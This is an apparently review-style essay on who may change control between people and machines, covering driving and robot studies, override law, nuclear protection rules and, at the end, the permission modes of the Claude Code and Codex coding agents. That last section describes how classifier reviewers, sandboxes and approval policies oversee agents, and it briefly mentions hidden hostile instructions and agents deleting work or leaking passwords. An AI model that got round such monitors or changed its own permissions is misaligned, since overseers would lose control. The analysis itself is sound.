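The closest thing to a fair comparison is a 2022 driving simulator study by Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*. It was about steering gain, which determines how far the front wheels turn when the driver turns the steering wheel. Turning the front wheels by one degree took 25 degrees at the steering wheel on the low setting and 12.5 degrees on the high setting. Low gain makes it easier to hold a straight line, while high gain reduces the work of steering through sharp curves.

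Each of the 24 drivers took the same road at a fixed 100 km/h, first swerving around slower cars, then driving straight, then taking a series of curves. On one drive, the car changed the gain at three places along the road. On another, the driver changed it with buttons, and an arrow on the dashboard recommended the same changes at the same places. The car and the driver therefore had the same two settings and much the same information about when to use them. The drivers also did drives with the gain fixed at each setting.

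Machine switching was better on the curves. Drivers rated their effort at 2.3 out of 7 when the car switched and 2.9 when they did, and the range of their positions across the lane was 2.8 meters with machine switching and 3.3 with their own. There were no significant differences on the other two stretches or in overall workload. Drivers in charge of switching did it 5.5 times on average, compared with three times for the car, and one driver took all the curves at low gain.

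This is fairly good evidence that automatic switching can help, but the experimenters knew the road and had chosen the three places in advance, as the planner does in Small and colleagues' robot system. The result shows that designers with perfect knowledge of the road can choose slightly better than drivers. A car that had to recognize an unfamiliar curve would sometimes get it wrong.

Two earlier studies cited by Melman and colleagues suggest that a machine with a poor trigger can increase people's workload. Sauer and colleagues (2012) found that workload was higher when the machine switched based on people's performance than when people switched themselves or the switch came at set events. The trigger may have been too insensitive, so the machine rarely adapted. Li and colleagues (2013) also found higher workload with machine switching, and participants considered the machine's triggers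 confusing or inappropriate. But participants who could choose the level of automation often picked the highest one, which left them little to do, so their lower workload may reflect more automation rather than better timing.

These results favor machine switching for reducing workload if the trigger is good, but the gains in performance are smaller and less consistent. Asking whether "the machine" chooses better is misleading because changing its trigger can reverse the answer.

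### Working alongside a robot

In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, the study that traced Calhoun's change of mind, 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a real robot arm. For one group, the robot set its own speed. It ran at full speed when the person was more than 75 centimeters away, slowed as the person came closer, and stopped at 25 centimeters. A second group used buttons to choose among three speeds. For a third group, the robot always ran at 65% of full speed.

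| | Constant speed | Person sets speed | Robot sets speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Average time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 381 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Absorption in the work ("flow") | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Demands of the task | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The robot had clearly better times, but the comparison is not a fair test of who chose better. The robot could run at any speed up to the maximum, while the people had only three settings and started at the middle one. The constant-speed group could not go faster, and the researchers call the comparison with it somewhat "unfair".

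The ratings are even less decisive. People felt more absorbed when the robot set its speed and reported greater demands when they set it themselves, but both differences were significant only in comparison with the constant-speed group. The reported demands also fell with practice, from 3.1 on the first gearbox to 1.7 on the fourth for those with buttons. The people with buttons changed the speed only about once each, usually to make the robot faster, so there was very little switching to study.

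*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) tested switching more directly, with a remotely operated robot in a simulated office. While doing a second task, the operator either drove the robot or monitored it as it drove itself. Only the operator could switch modes in one condition and only the robot could in the other, whereas either side could switch the disaster-site robots. Robot switching made the work more efficient and reduced workload more than operator switching did, but it left operators less aware of the situation.

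This trade-off is plausible because someone who must decide when to take over has a reason to keep watching. But the study measured *perceived* awareness, and people who make that decision may feel better informed than they are.

Bailey and colleagues tested awareness by blanking the screen and asking participants to recall instrument readings. Average accuracy was 68% with brain-signal switching and 64% with the key, not a significant difference. Participants whose attitudes made them prone to trust automation too much recalled fewer readings than others when they followed another person's switching schedule, but their attitudes made little difference when their own brain signals controlled the switching. Machine switching therefore doesn't always make people less aware of their instruments. However, it did leave Montgomery's students less sure who was handling the gauges, arguably the kind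 of awareness that matters most for control.

### Felt autonomy and preference

In the gearbox study, people who set the robot's speed themselves reported significantly more autonomy than those whose robot ran at a constant speed. People whose robot set its own speed gave ratings similar to those who set it themselves, but with only six people in this group, the difference from the constant-speed group was not significant. The researchers suggest one explanation for the similar ratings: these people had indirect control, since they could slow the robot by moving closer to it. People may feel in charge of a machine that follows a simple, visible rule even when they have no formal authority over it.

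Drivers in the steering study disagreed more than the averages suggest. Twelve of the 24 ranked automatic switching first among the four systems, but ten ranked it third or last. Nine gave first place to the system they switched themselves, and only four ranked it third or last. Asked to choose between the two, 11 preferred the car to switch and 13 preferred to do it themselves. A manufacturer that chose automatic switching for its better lane-keeping would therefore disappoint many customers.

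Drivers who preferred one gain could leave it on when they controlled the switch. Some of the value of human switching may therefore come from drivers' different preferences rather than better timing. An automatic system that drivers could turn off would keep much of that benefit.

### Handing over moves and cases to an AI

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people divide decisions with an AI, using a form of chess in which one partner picks the type of piece and the other chooses the move. On every turn, the human player decided which job to do, and the AI did the other. The eight players ranged from novices to advanced club players, and the AI always played at an intermediate level, which the researchers did not reveal.

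The researchers analyzed 381 choices, including 133 switches from one job to the other. Moves after a switch were slightly worse, losing an average of 0.43 pawns, compared with 0.33 when the player kept the same job. But this does not show that switching hurt their play, because players tended to switch in more critical positions, where mistakes may have been more likely anyway. No machine chose the jobs, so the study can't show whether one would have chosen better.

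Many players said they let the AI pick the piece when there were too many options, and picked it themselves when they wanted to protect something valuable. They also revised their trust in the AI during the game. Before playing, they had said which job they would prefer with different partners, but only three of the eight behaved as they had predicted. Designers who ask people in advance when they want control may therefore get unreliable answers.

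Nargund and colleagues also trained a program to predict switches from players' gaze, facial expressions and positions on the board. With accurate predictions, a machine could offer to switch just when the person wanted to. The program's best accuracy was about 65%, but always predicting "no switch" would also be right on about 65% of turns. The program made a prediction every second rather than every turn, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that it is not ready to be used for timing such offers.

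Delegation experiments test more directly whether people know when to hand over a task. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI classify images. The AI alone was more accurate than the people. When the AI decided which images to pass to a person, they did better together than the AI did alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. There was no such gain when people decided which images to pass to the AI.

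The right to decide who handles each image is a form of change authority, and it matters who holds it. Suppose that out of 100 images, the AI classifies 80 correctly and the person would classify 70 correctly.

| Who decides | How the images are divided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The AI does all of them | 80 |
| The AI | It passes on the 30 it is least sure of; it would get 15 of these right, and the person gets 20 | 85 |
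| A person who knows their own ability | They keep 30 they feel sure of and get 28 right; the AI gets 56 of the other 70 | 84 |
| A person who does not | They keep 30 they feel sure of and get 21 right; the AI gets 56 of the other 70 | 77 |

The person in the last row is no worse at classifying images than the one above, but cannot tell which images they will get right. They keep images that the AI would have handled better, so the team does worse than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that their participants' main problem was poor judgment of which images were hard. The participants delegated fairly sensibly given that judgment, and they did not dislike the AI.

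A good decision also requires an estimate of how well the AI will do, so poor self-knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. In *AI Knowledge* (2023), Pinski, Adam and Benlian taught some of their 111 participants about AI. These participants' delegation decisions more closely matched their own assessments of whether they or the AI suited each task, and this closer match improved performance. The lesson also made them less inclined to use AI in the future.

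In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues studied 196 participants and found that both performance and satisfaction improved when an AI chose which cases to give them, whether or not they knew that the AI was choosing. The researchers attribute the improvements to participants' greater confidence in their own ability to do the task.

These results are the strongest evidence that a machine can be better than people at deciding who should do what, but they carry over poorly to driving or flying. An image does not change while a person looks at it, and someone who ignored the previous 20 can still classify the next one. A car that handed control to the driver at the hardest moments would create the sudden handovers that the HAVEit team tried to prevent. The gain also depends on people doing better than the AI on the cases that are hard for it, and there will be fewer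 such cases as AI improves.

### What small samples and easy tasks leave undecided

In small experiments, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two arrangements are equally good. With six people in one group and 11 in the other, as in the gearbox study, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group above about 93% of the other. With 18 in each group, as in Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the difference still has to be almost one standard deviation. Switching could therefore affect autonomy or awareness substantially without producing a significant difference in either study.

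The tasks were also milder than the situations designers worry about. The gearbox assemblers rated their work as undemanding, and Montgomery's students worked for less than ten minutes at a time, which Montgomery thought was probably too short for their vigilance to fade. The case for machine switching rests largely on situations where people are overloaded or have stopped paying attention, so these experiments may understate its benefits.

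The experiments may also understate the dangers of letting the machine choose when to switch. In the steering study, the car always switched where the experimenters intended, so drivers never had to notice a wrong change and reverse it. To test both concerns, researchers would have to give people hours of uneventful work and then, without warning, either a sudden surge in workload or a switch the machine should not have made.

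## Responsibility, law and the right to override

A machine may be the wrong party to hold change authority even if it usually picks better moments to switch, because a person often has to answer for the result. A court can fine or jail a driver after a crash, but it cannot punish a steering system. Whether punishing the driver is fair depends partly on what the driver could have changed. A driver whose car has locked the steering has no more control over it than a bus passenger has, and hardly anyone would blame a passenger for a bus crash. It is harder to judge a driver who was allowed to take over but had only half a second to do it.

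### Responsible without authority

People are in a *double bind* between responsibility and authority when they must answer for an outcome but are not allowed to do what it requires. David Woods and the physician Richard Cook wrote about this problem in 2002, as did the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. For example, a nurse might be responsible for a patient's pain relief while the drug pump will not deliver any dose above a set limit. If the patient needs more, the nurse must answer either for the patient's suffering or for breaking the rules by bypassing the pump.

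Dekker describes a similar trap with written procedures. When a checklist doesn't fit the situation, a crew may later face blame for being inflexible if it follows the checklist, or for ignoring the checklist if it departs from it and fails.

The hospital could resolve the nurse's bind by letting the nurse exceed the limit or by holding whoever set the limit responsible for it. It could also add an override that the nurse has no realistic chance of using. The nurse would then have formal authority but might be worse off than before, because a lawyer could point out that nobody used the override. The rule that authority should not exceed ability excludes this last option.

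### The override that the HAVEit designers kept

The HAVEit designers knowingly broke that rule. Because the law required it, they let drivers override the car even in an emergency too sudden for a driver to handle. If the emergency is real, this right is useless at best. A driver who looks up during an automatic swerve and grabs the wheel may steer back towards the obstacle.

But the car may also swerve for an obstacle that isn't there, and then the driver can see that the road is empty and has all their usual ability. The design therefore breaks the rule when the obstacle is real but may satisfy it when there is none, and the designers had to choose one arrangement for both cases.

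The value of the override depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by grabbing the wheel drivers spoil 3% of the machine's justified takeovers and correct 40% of its unjustified ones.

| Unjustified takeovers per 1,000 | Good maneuvers spoiled | Bad maneuvers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 |

The override is probably worth having in the top row, but probably not in the bottom row unless a false swerve does much more harm than a missed one. As the HAVEit team understood the law, though, it required the override however reliable the car became.

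### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Campaigners objected that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals is not really in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to understand what it can do and why its effects matter morally.

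In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) tried to turn these conditions into properties that engineers can build. One property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. As in the HAVEit team's rule, ability includes having enough time, so a car that alerts the driver at the last second lacks this property, however skilled the driver is.

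Their other main example is hiring, where software scores candidates' recorded interviews and a manager has the final say. A manager who approves the software's list without assessing anyone has final authority but very little control. A more conscientious manager might not do much better, because the software in this example doesn't explain its scores.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat ability and authority as things a machine can have, but responsibility as exclusive to people, so whenever a machine gains authority, somebody has to take on the accompanying responsibility. They name engineers, designers, operators, users and managers as candidates, and want organizations to log the human decisions behind a machine's actions so that investigators can trace the actions back to those decisions.

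*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) links ability, authority, autonomy, control and accountability in a chain. Autonomy here means that other influences leave the person enough freedom to affect the outcome. Only someone with enough ability, authority and autonomy can have meaningful control, and only then is it reasonable to hold them accountable. People who are held accountable for a machine they are unable to control are in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

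The "bow tie" in the title is a diagram with the critical moment at its center, what led up to it on the left and the consequences on the right. The left side matters because people can exercise control in advance. A drunk driver who crashes may have been unable to see or steer properly, but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving.

This example shows that the rule about ability must specify a time. Someone supervising an automated car who starts watching a film chooses to give up their ability to take over, like the drunk driver, but someone whose attention fades after three hours of watching an empty motorway does not. Researchers have warned designers about this loss of attention since Fitts's report of 1951. Both people may be equally slow to take the wheel, but the designers bear a much larger share of the responsibility for the second delay.

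Laws that keep the driver responsible also tend to assume that driving gets easier as cars do more of it. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) counted the behaviors a newly licensed European driver needs, separating them into practised skills, learned rules and reasoning in unfamiliar situations.

| | Manual driving | Car steers and controls speed, driver supervises |
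|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 |
| Reasoning in unfamiliar situations | 65 | 81 |

Moving from driving to supervising removes 14 skills and four rules but adds 16 kinds of reasoning. The counts come from driving standards and other literature, with some gaps filled by inference, and they don't measure how hard each item is. Still, they make it doubtful that being able to drive is enough to be able to supervise.

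### How the law assigns the two authorities

Legal rules on override rarely use the terms control authority and change authority, but they assign both. The table covers the main rules for cars, the EU's rule on human oversight of AI, and a rule for nuclear plants that withholds the right to override.

| Rule | Who may start a transition | Who may refuse it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
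| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | Left to vehicle regulations and national law | The driver, if the system does not meet international vehicle regulations | Not specified |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The driver, in either direction; the car may demand that the driver take over | The car may briefly resist the driver if a collision is imminent | The car stops |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | The driver; some systems may also start maneuvers | The driver | Warnings escalate, then the car stops |
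| New UN rules, with a person on standby | The person or the system | The system may keep control until the person is ready | The system brings the car to a safer state |
| New UN rules, with nobody on standby | The system has no one in the car to hand over to | Nobody in the car | The system brings the car to a safer state |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | The system may not refuse | Usually not specified |
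| Nuclear protection systems | The system or the operators | Nobody, until the action is complete | The action goes ahead |

### From the driver's control to the car's

The Vienna Convention of 1968 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 8 requires drivers to be able at all times to control their vehicles or guide their animals. Flemisch and colleagues see the reference to animals as a loophole. A coachman does not control each of a horse's steps, so the convention has always allowed looser control than steering a car by hand.

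Two amendments have since loosened the requirement explicitly. Under paragraph 5*bis* of Article 8, in force since 2016, a driving system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if either it meets international vehicle regulations or the driver can override it or switch it off. Article 34*bis*, in force since 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an approved automated driving system is in use, but only in countries whose own laws provide for such systems.

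The convention therefore leaves most of the detail to the vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. Only the driver may switch the system on. The car must check that the driver is available, for example from blinking or deliberate head movements, and signal the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. If the driver does not take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may begin stopping sooner after a severe failure.

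Drivers can normally take control by steering or braking. But if the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it is allowed to reduce or suppress that input. It is also allowed to delay disengaging during an emergency maneuver until the danger has passed. The HAVEit team believed it lacked this permission. Manufacturers do not have to use it, but those who do can avoid the inconsistency that the team accepted.

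UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under its 2024 text, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor the road and the system. Some of these systems may start a maneuver, such as a lane change, on their own. This is consistent in principle with the driver's responsibility because the driver may override everything, but in practice it depends on the driver's attention. The car therefore has to monitor that attention and warn the driver when it lapses.

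*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety organization ETSC, criticizes a wider version of these rules that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. ETSC considers the newly permitted features risky. The objection is reasonable on the principle that responsibility should match ability, because each new maneuver the car may start is one more thing the driver must catch in time, while the driver remains fully responsible.

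### The new UN rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully self-driving cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a UN regulation for countries that recognize each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on July 30, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice.

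The rules distinguish systems that have a *fallback user*, a person in the car who must be ready to take over, from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, the system has to check that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the system brings the car to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place.

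Readiness is hard to define. The working papers that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes discuss at length where the user should be looking. The proposed guidance lists the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display as relevant zones, and may require the user to have looked at one or several of them, depending on the situation. A user could pass such a test without understanding the traffic, just as drivers could pass HAVEit's test by holding the wheel.

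In the same papers, a police officer outside the car can also cause a transition of control that neither the user nor the system would otherwise have made. If the officer orders the car to pull over or avoid a certain road, the system may respond by handing control to the fallback user. The manufacturer may instead arrange for remote intervention, or for the officer to drive.

The working group has listed deactivation of the system among the provisions to amend or improve, so the conditions under which a user may switch the system off could still change.

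In cars without a fallback user, there is little responsibility left to assign to the occupants. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles exempt them from monitoring whether the driver is available, which makes sense because nobody in the car has a duty to take over.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles come close to Cavalcante Siebert and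 colleagues' requirement, although they do not list time among the things overseers must have.

The Act clearly assigns the power to override but mostly leaves open what happens when nobody uses it. If a recruiter never looks at the software's rejections, Article 14 does not determine whether they take effect, although EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made entirely by machine. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a person in a crowd by their face. Apart from some exemptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, where nothing happens without approval.

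These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Cars mostly fall outside Article 14, because the EU regulates them through vehicle-approval rules and only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

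### A safety action that nobody may interrupt

Nuclear plants have protection systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling when measurements cross a limit. US regulations incorporate IEEE Standard 603, which requires that a protective action continue to completion once started, whether by the system or by an operator. Returning the equipment to normal afterwards requires deliberate action by an operator.

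Either party can therefore move the plant towards safety, and neither can stop the move halfway, but only people can move it back. Change authority is directional here, as in HAVEit, but without the override.

The main reason is that a half-finished action can leave the plant in a condition the engineers never analyzed. The signal that triggered a shutdown may also disappear as soon as the shutdown begins to work, well before the reactor is safe. And operators may misread the plant in the first minutes of an accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument led them to believe there was too much water in the system. In fact the reactor was losing water, and about half its core melted.

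The rule might not have prevented that accident. Control rods drop into a reactor within seconds, leaving operators little to interrupt, but emergency cooling may have to run for many hours while conditions change. The standard therefore lets designers allow operators to intervene deliberately. The International Atomic Energy Agency also requires designs to prevent operator actions that could compromise the protection system, without counteracting correct ones.

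Withholding the override makes sense for a reactor, for reasons that seldom apply to cars and aircraft. Shutting a reactor down and keeping it cooled is safer in almost any emergency. An unnecessary shutdown costs a lot of money but rarely endangers anyone. But a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Engineers can also make false shutdowns rare. Many protection systems have four separate measuring channels and act when any two agree. If each channel independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time, two or more will do so at once about 0.06% of the time. The system misses a real danger only when at least three channels miss it, which happens about four times in a million if each independently misses it 1% of the time. MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor at a time, so it had no such protection against a false reading.

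The arrangement also fits the consistency rule better than HAVEit's does. Operators who cannot stop a shutdown have no authority over it while it runs, so a sensible plant owner will not hold them responsible for the lost electricity.

### Moving responsibility to the people who set the rules

Defenders of machine authority can therefore reply that responsibility remains when a person loses the override, and that it can move to the people who decided in advance who may start each change and who may refuse it. Those people had the authority to choose and usually had months to test their choice, whereas the driver had half a second to act.

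Lawmakers have begun to follow this reasoning. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose main provisions are not yet in force, protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself and makes an authorized company responsible instead. Once the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out, the protection ends and the person takes back both the duty to drive and the responsibility for it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The FIA, a motoring federation, wants users not to be held responsible while the system is driving (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

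The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, count software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controlled the software, for example through updates. This ties the manufacturer's responsibility to its authority to change the system's rules, an authority the driver does not have.

The reply is weaker where designers cannot foresee what their system will do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that learning systems can behave in new ways that even their programmers find hard to explain. Flemisch and colleagues call rules set in advance *indirect control*, and warn that such control becomes less predictable as time passes and the situation grows more complex. They think most people would at some point stop calling it control. A company can still pay compensation for an accident that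 nobody could have foreseen, but blaming one of its engineers is harder to justify.

A company can also avoid responsibility by assigning authority to someone else. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driving seat had full authority to brake, but was watching a television show on a phone. US investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had designed that software to wait a second before braking hard.

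The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits the operator, who could have regained most of their ability to prevent the crash by putting the phone away. But Uber's managers had made the operator's attention the last safeguard and then removed the colleague who might have noticed it failing. Holding the managers responsible as well would not have excused the operator, because adding to one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

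To divide responsibility fairly, investigators need to know who held which authority at each moment. Regulation 157 helps by requiring cars to record when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover demand, or suppresses the driver's input. These records do not show who in the company set the threshold for suppressing that input, or what they knew at the time.

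## AI agents and the permissions they work under

AI agents that write software work under limits. Users and their employers can read most of these limits and edit many of them, whereas drivers never see the threshold at which a car suppresses their steering. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands to test the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. These steps form a control loop in which the agent controls a computer. An agent that makes a bad choice may delete someone's work, leak a password or publish unfinished software.

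Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, each offer several permission modes that determine what the agent may do without asking. These modes are levels of automation in the sense used for cars and aircraft.

### What each mode permits

The table combines Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with two OpenAI guides, *Agent approvals & security* and *权限* (the Chinese edition of the permissions page).

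| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | When it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Read files | Before most edits, commands and network use |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Read, and create, edit, move or delete files in the working folder | Before most other commands and network use |
| Claude Code: Plan | Read, and explore with commands that a second model approves | Before it edits anything |
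| Claude Code: Auto | Anything that a second model does not block | Rarely, for example where the user has written a rule that requires it |
| Claude Code: Don't ask | Read, and use tools approved beforehand | Never; Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Before a few actions, such as deleting the user's home folder |
| Codex: Read-only | Read files | Before edits, commands and network use |
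| Codex: Ask for approval | Read, edit and run routine commands in the project folder | Before it uses the internet or goes outside the folder |
| Codex: Approve for me | The same | At the same points, but a reviewing model usually answers |
| Codex: Full access | Everything, including internet use | Never |

Codex limits an agent's ability with a *sandbox* and its authority with an approval policy. The sandbox, enforced by the operating system, restricts which files and websites the agent's commands can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. Claude Code has the same two layers, although its sandbox is optional in most modes.

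The right to perceive is also separate from the right to act. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles in which a user or employer marks each folder "read", "write" or "deny" and allows or blocks individual websites. In one example, the agent may change most of a project, but one folder is read-only, and the agent is not allowed to read the files where programmers usually keep passwords. Earlier agent researchers wrote permissions and prohibitions in much the same form.

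Auto mode is harder to place on the ten-level scale because the agent needs approval from another machine, and the scale has no level for that. Before most commands run, a second model, the classifier, checks them against the user's requests and a list of dangerous actions. It blocks, for example, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to software already in public use. The classifier normally does not see the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so a hostile instruction hidden in them cannot influence it directly. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor, but warns that it does not guarantee safety.

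### Who may change the mode

Users hold most of the change authority. They switch permission modes by pressing two keys in Claude Code, and by using a menu or typing a command in Codex. Some changes are deliberately harder to make. A Claude Code user can enter bypass mode only if it was enabled when the session started. The first time they use it, the user must also accept responsibility, in a dialog, for whatever the agent does without permission checks. The dialog makes clear that the user is responsible, but it doesn't make them any better at catching a bad command.

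The agent can propose a change of mode but cannot make one. In plan mode, Claude studies the project and presents a plan. The user can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or tell Claude to keep planning. Such a proposal corresponds to the dashed arrow in the diagram by Flemisch and colleagues. As of September 2026, Claude could not change the mode even when the user asked it to in the chat. The classifier also blocks Claude from operating Claude Code's own controls, and Codex cannot normally edit the settings folder inside a project.

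Two details of Claude Code's interface make it easier for a user to change modes by mistake. When the agent asks to run a single command, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who only wants to allow that command can pick this answer by mistake and leave the agent in auto mode for the rest of the session. In plan mode, the keys that normally exit the mode approve the plan instead if the approval prompt is open. The crew at Nagoya also had trouble with a control whose effect depended on the mode. A Claude Code user can switch back, but the agent may already have acted.

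One transition happens without the user asking for it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The user cannot alter these thresholds. This is adaptive automation by a fixed rule, and it moves decisions only towards the person. (When the agent is running unattended and has nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work.)

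In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown before it runs the most destructive commands, such as one that deletes the user's home folder. If nobody answers, the command does not run. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, by contrast, the action goes ahead if nobody answers.

Employers can restrict the user's choices. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates *requirements*, which users cannot override, from *managed defaults*, which users can change during a session but which return the next time Codex starts. An employer might forbid full access as a requirement and switch the network off as a default. In its own configuration, OpenAI allows only the sandboxed modes and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar website. Anthropic's customers can similarly set the mode in which sessions start or remove a mode.

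These limits apply only if the software receives them. If Codex cannot download an employer's cloud-managed requirements and has no valid saved copy, it starts without them. By contrast, if an automatic review fails, the action does not run.

The makers of agents also have change authority, over which permission settings are available. Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely. In August 2026, OpenAI retired a Codex setting called "untrusted", under which the agent asked before running any command not known to be safe. According to Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, sessions with the old setting now stop with an error until the user removes it.

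| Who | Change authority in Claude Code | Change authority in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User | May select any available mode; bypass only if enabled at the start | May select any mode the employer allows |
| Employer | May set the starting mode and remove the auto and bypass modes | May set starting values, forbid modes and require automatic review |
| Agent | May propose a plan, whose approval changes the mode | May ask for access beyond its limits |
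| Reviewing model | None directly, but repeated blocks return decisions to the user | None; may approve or refuse single requests |
| Maker | Sets the menu and the built-in starting mode; may turn off auto mode | Sets the menu and the built-in defaults |

Both products come close to the strong form of the view that only people should change who is in control. No machine in the table is allowed to select a mode that gives the agent more freedom. But a person who selects auto mode once might not make another decision for hours, while a machine approves or blocks each action.

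Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If a user tells Claude not to upload any changes, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the ban, even if Claude judges that the time has come. Permission must be more precise than a ban. The user must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. A ban stated in conversation is less reliable than a setting, because Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space and can drop the sentence containing the ban. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for anyone who needs a guarantee.

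### How people use their right to approve and interrupt

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users had been approving 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

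Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. Their higher rate of interruption suggests that many of them are still watching, although people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that no longer stops to ask. The 93% approval rate may mean that most requests were reasonable, or that users had stopped reading them, which is the perfunctory consent that worried Billings. To find out, researchers would have to mix in requests that a careful user should refuse. All three figures come from before auto mode became the usual starting mode, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions now.

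OpenAI argues for automatic review on the grounds that a team of agents cannot stop work every few minutes to wait for a person's permission to open a web page. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. A person who had to read about 100 reasonable requests to find each bad one would probably become careless, as people do when they watch reliable machines. But the snapshot doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right seven. The reviewer is also another Codex agent, so it may misjudge the same situations as the agent it reviews.

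OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox does stay the same size, but the phrase is less accurate about authority, because the user has given up the decision about each request. After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way to do the job or stop and ask the user.

### What older research on handing over control offers

Users usually tell an agent what result they want, but say much less about which decisions they want to make themselves. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, November 2026), a review, gives the example of a personal assistant that organizes a busy week. The assistant may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, even if the user never said so. It has to ask about some decisions, because otherwise it will eventually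 cancel a meeting the user wanted to keep, but it would be little help if it asked about all of them.

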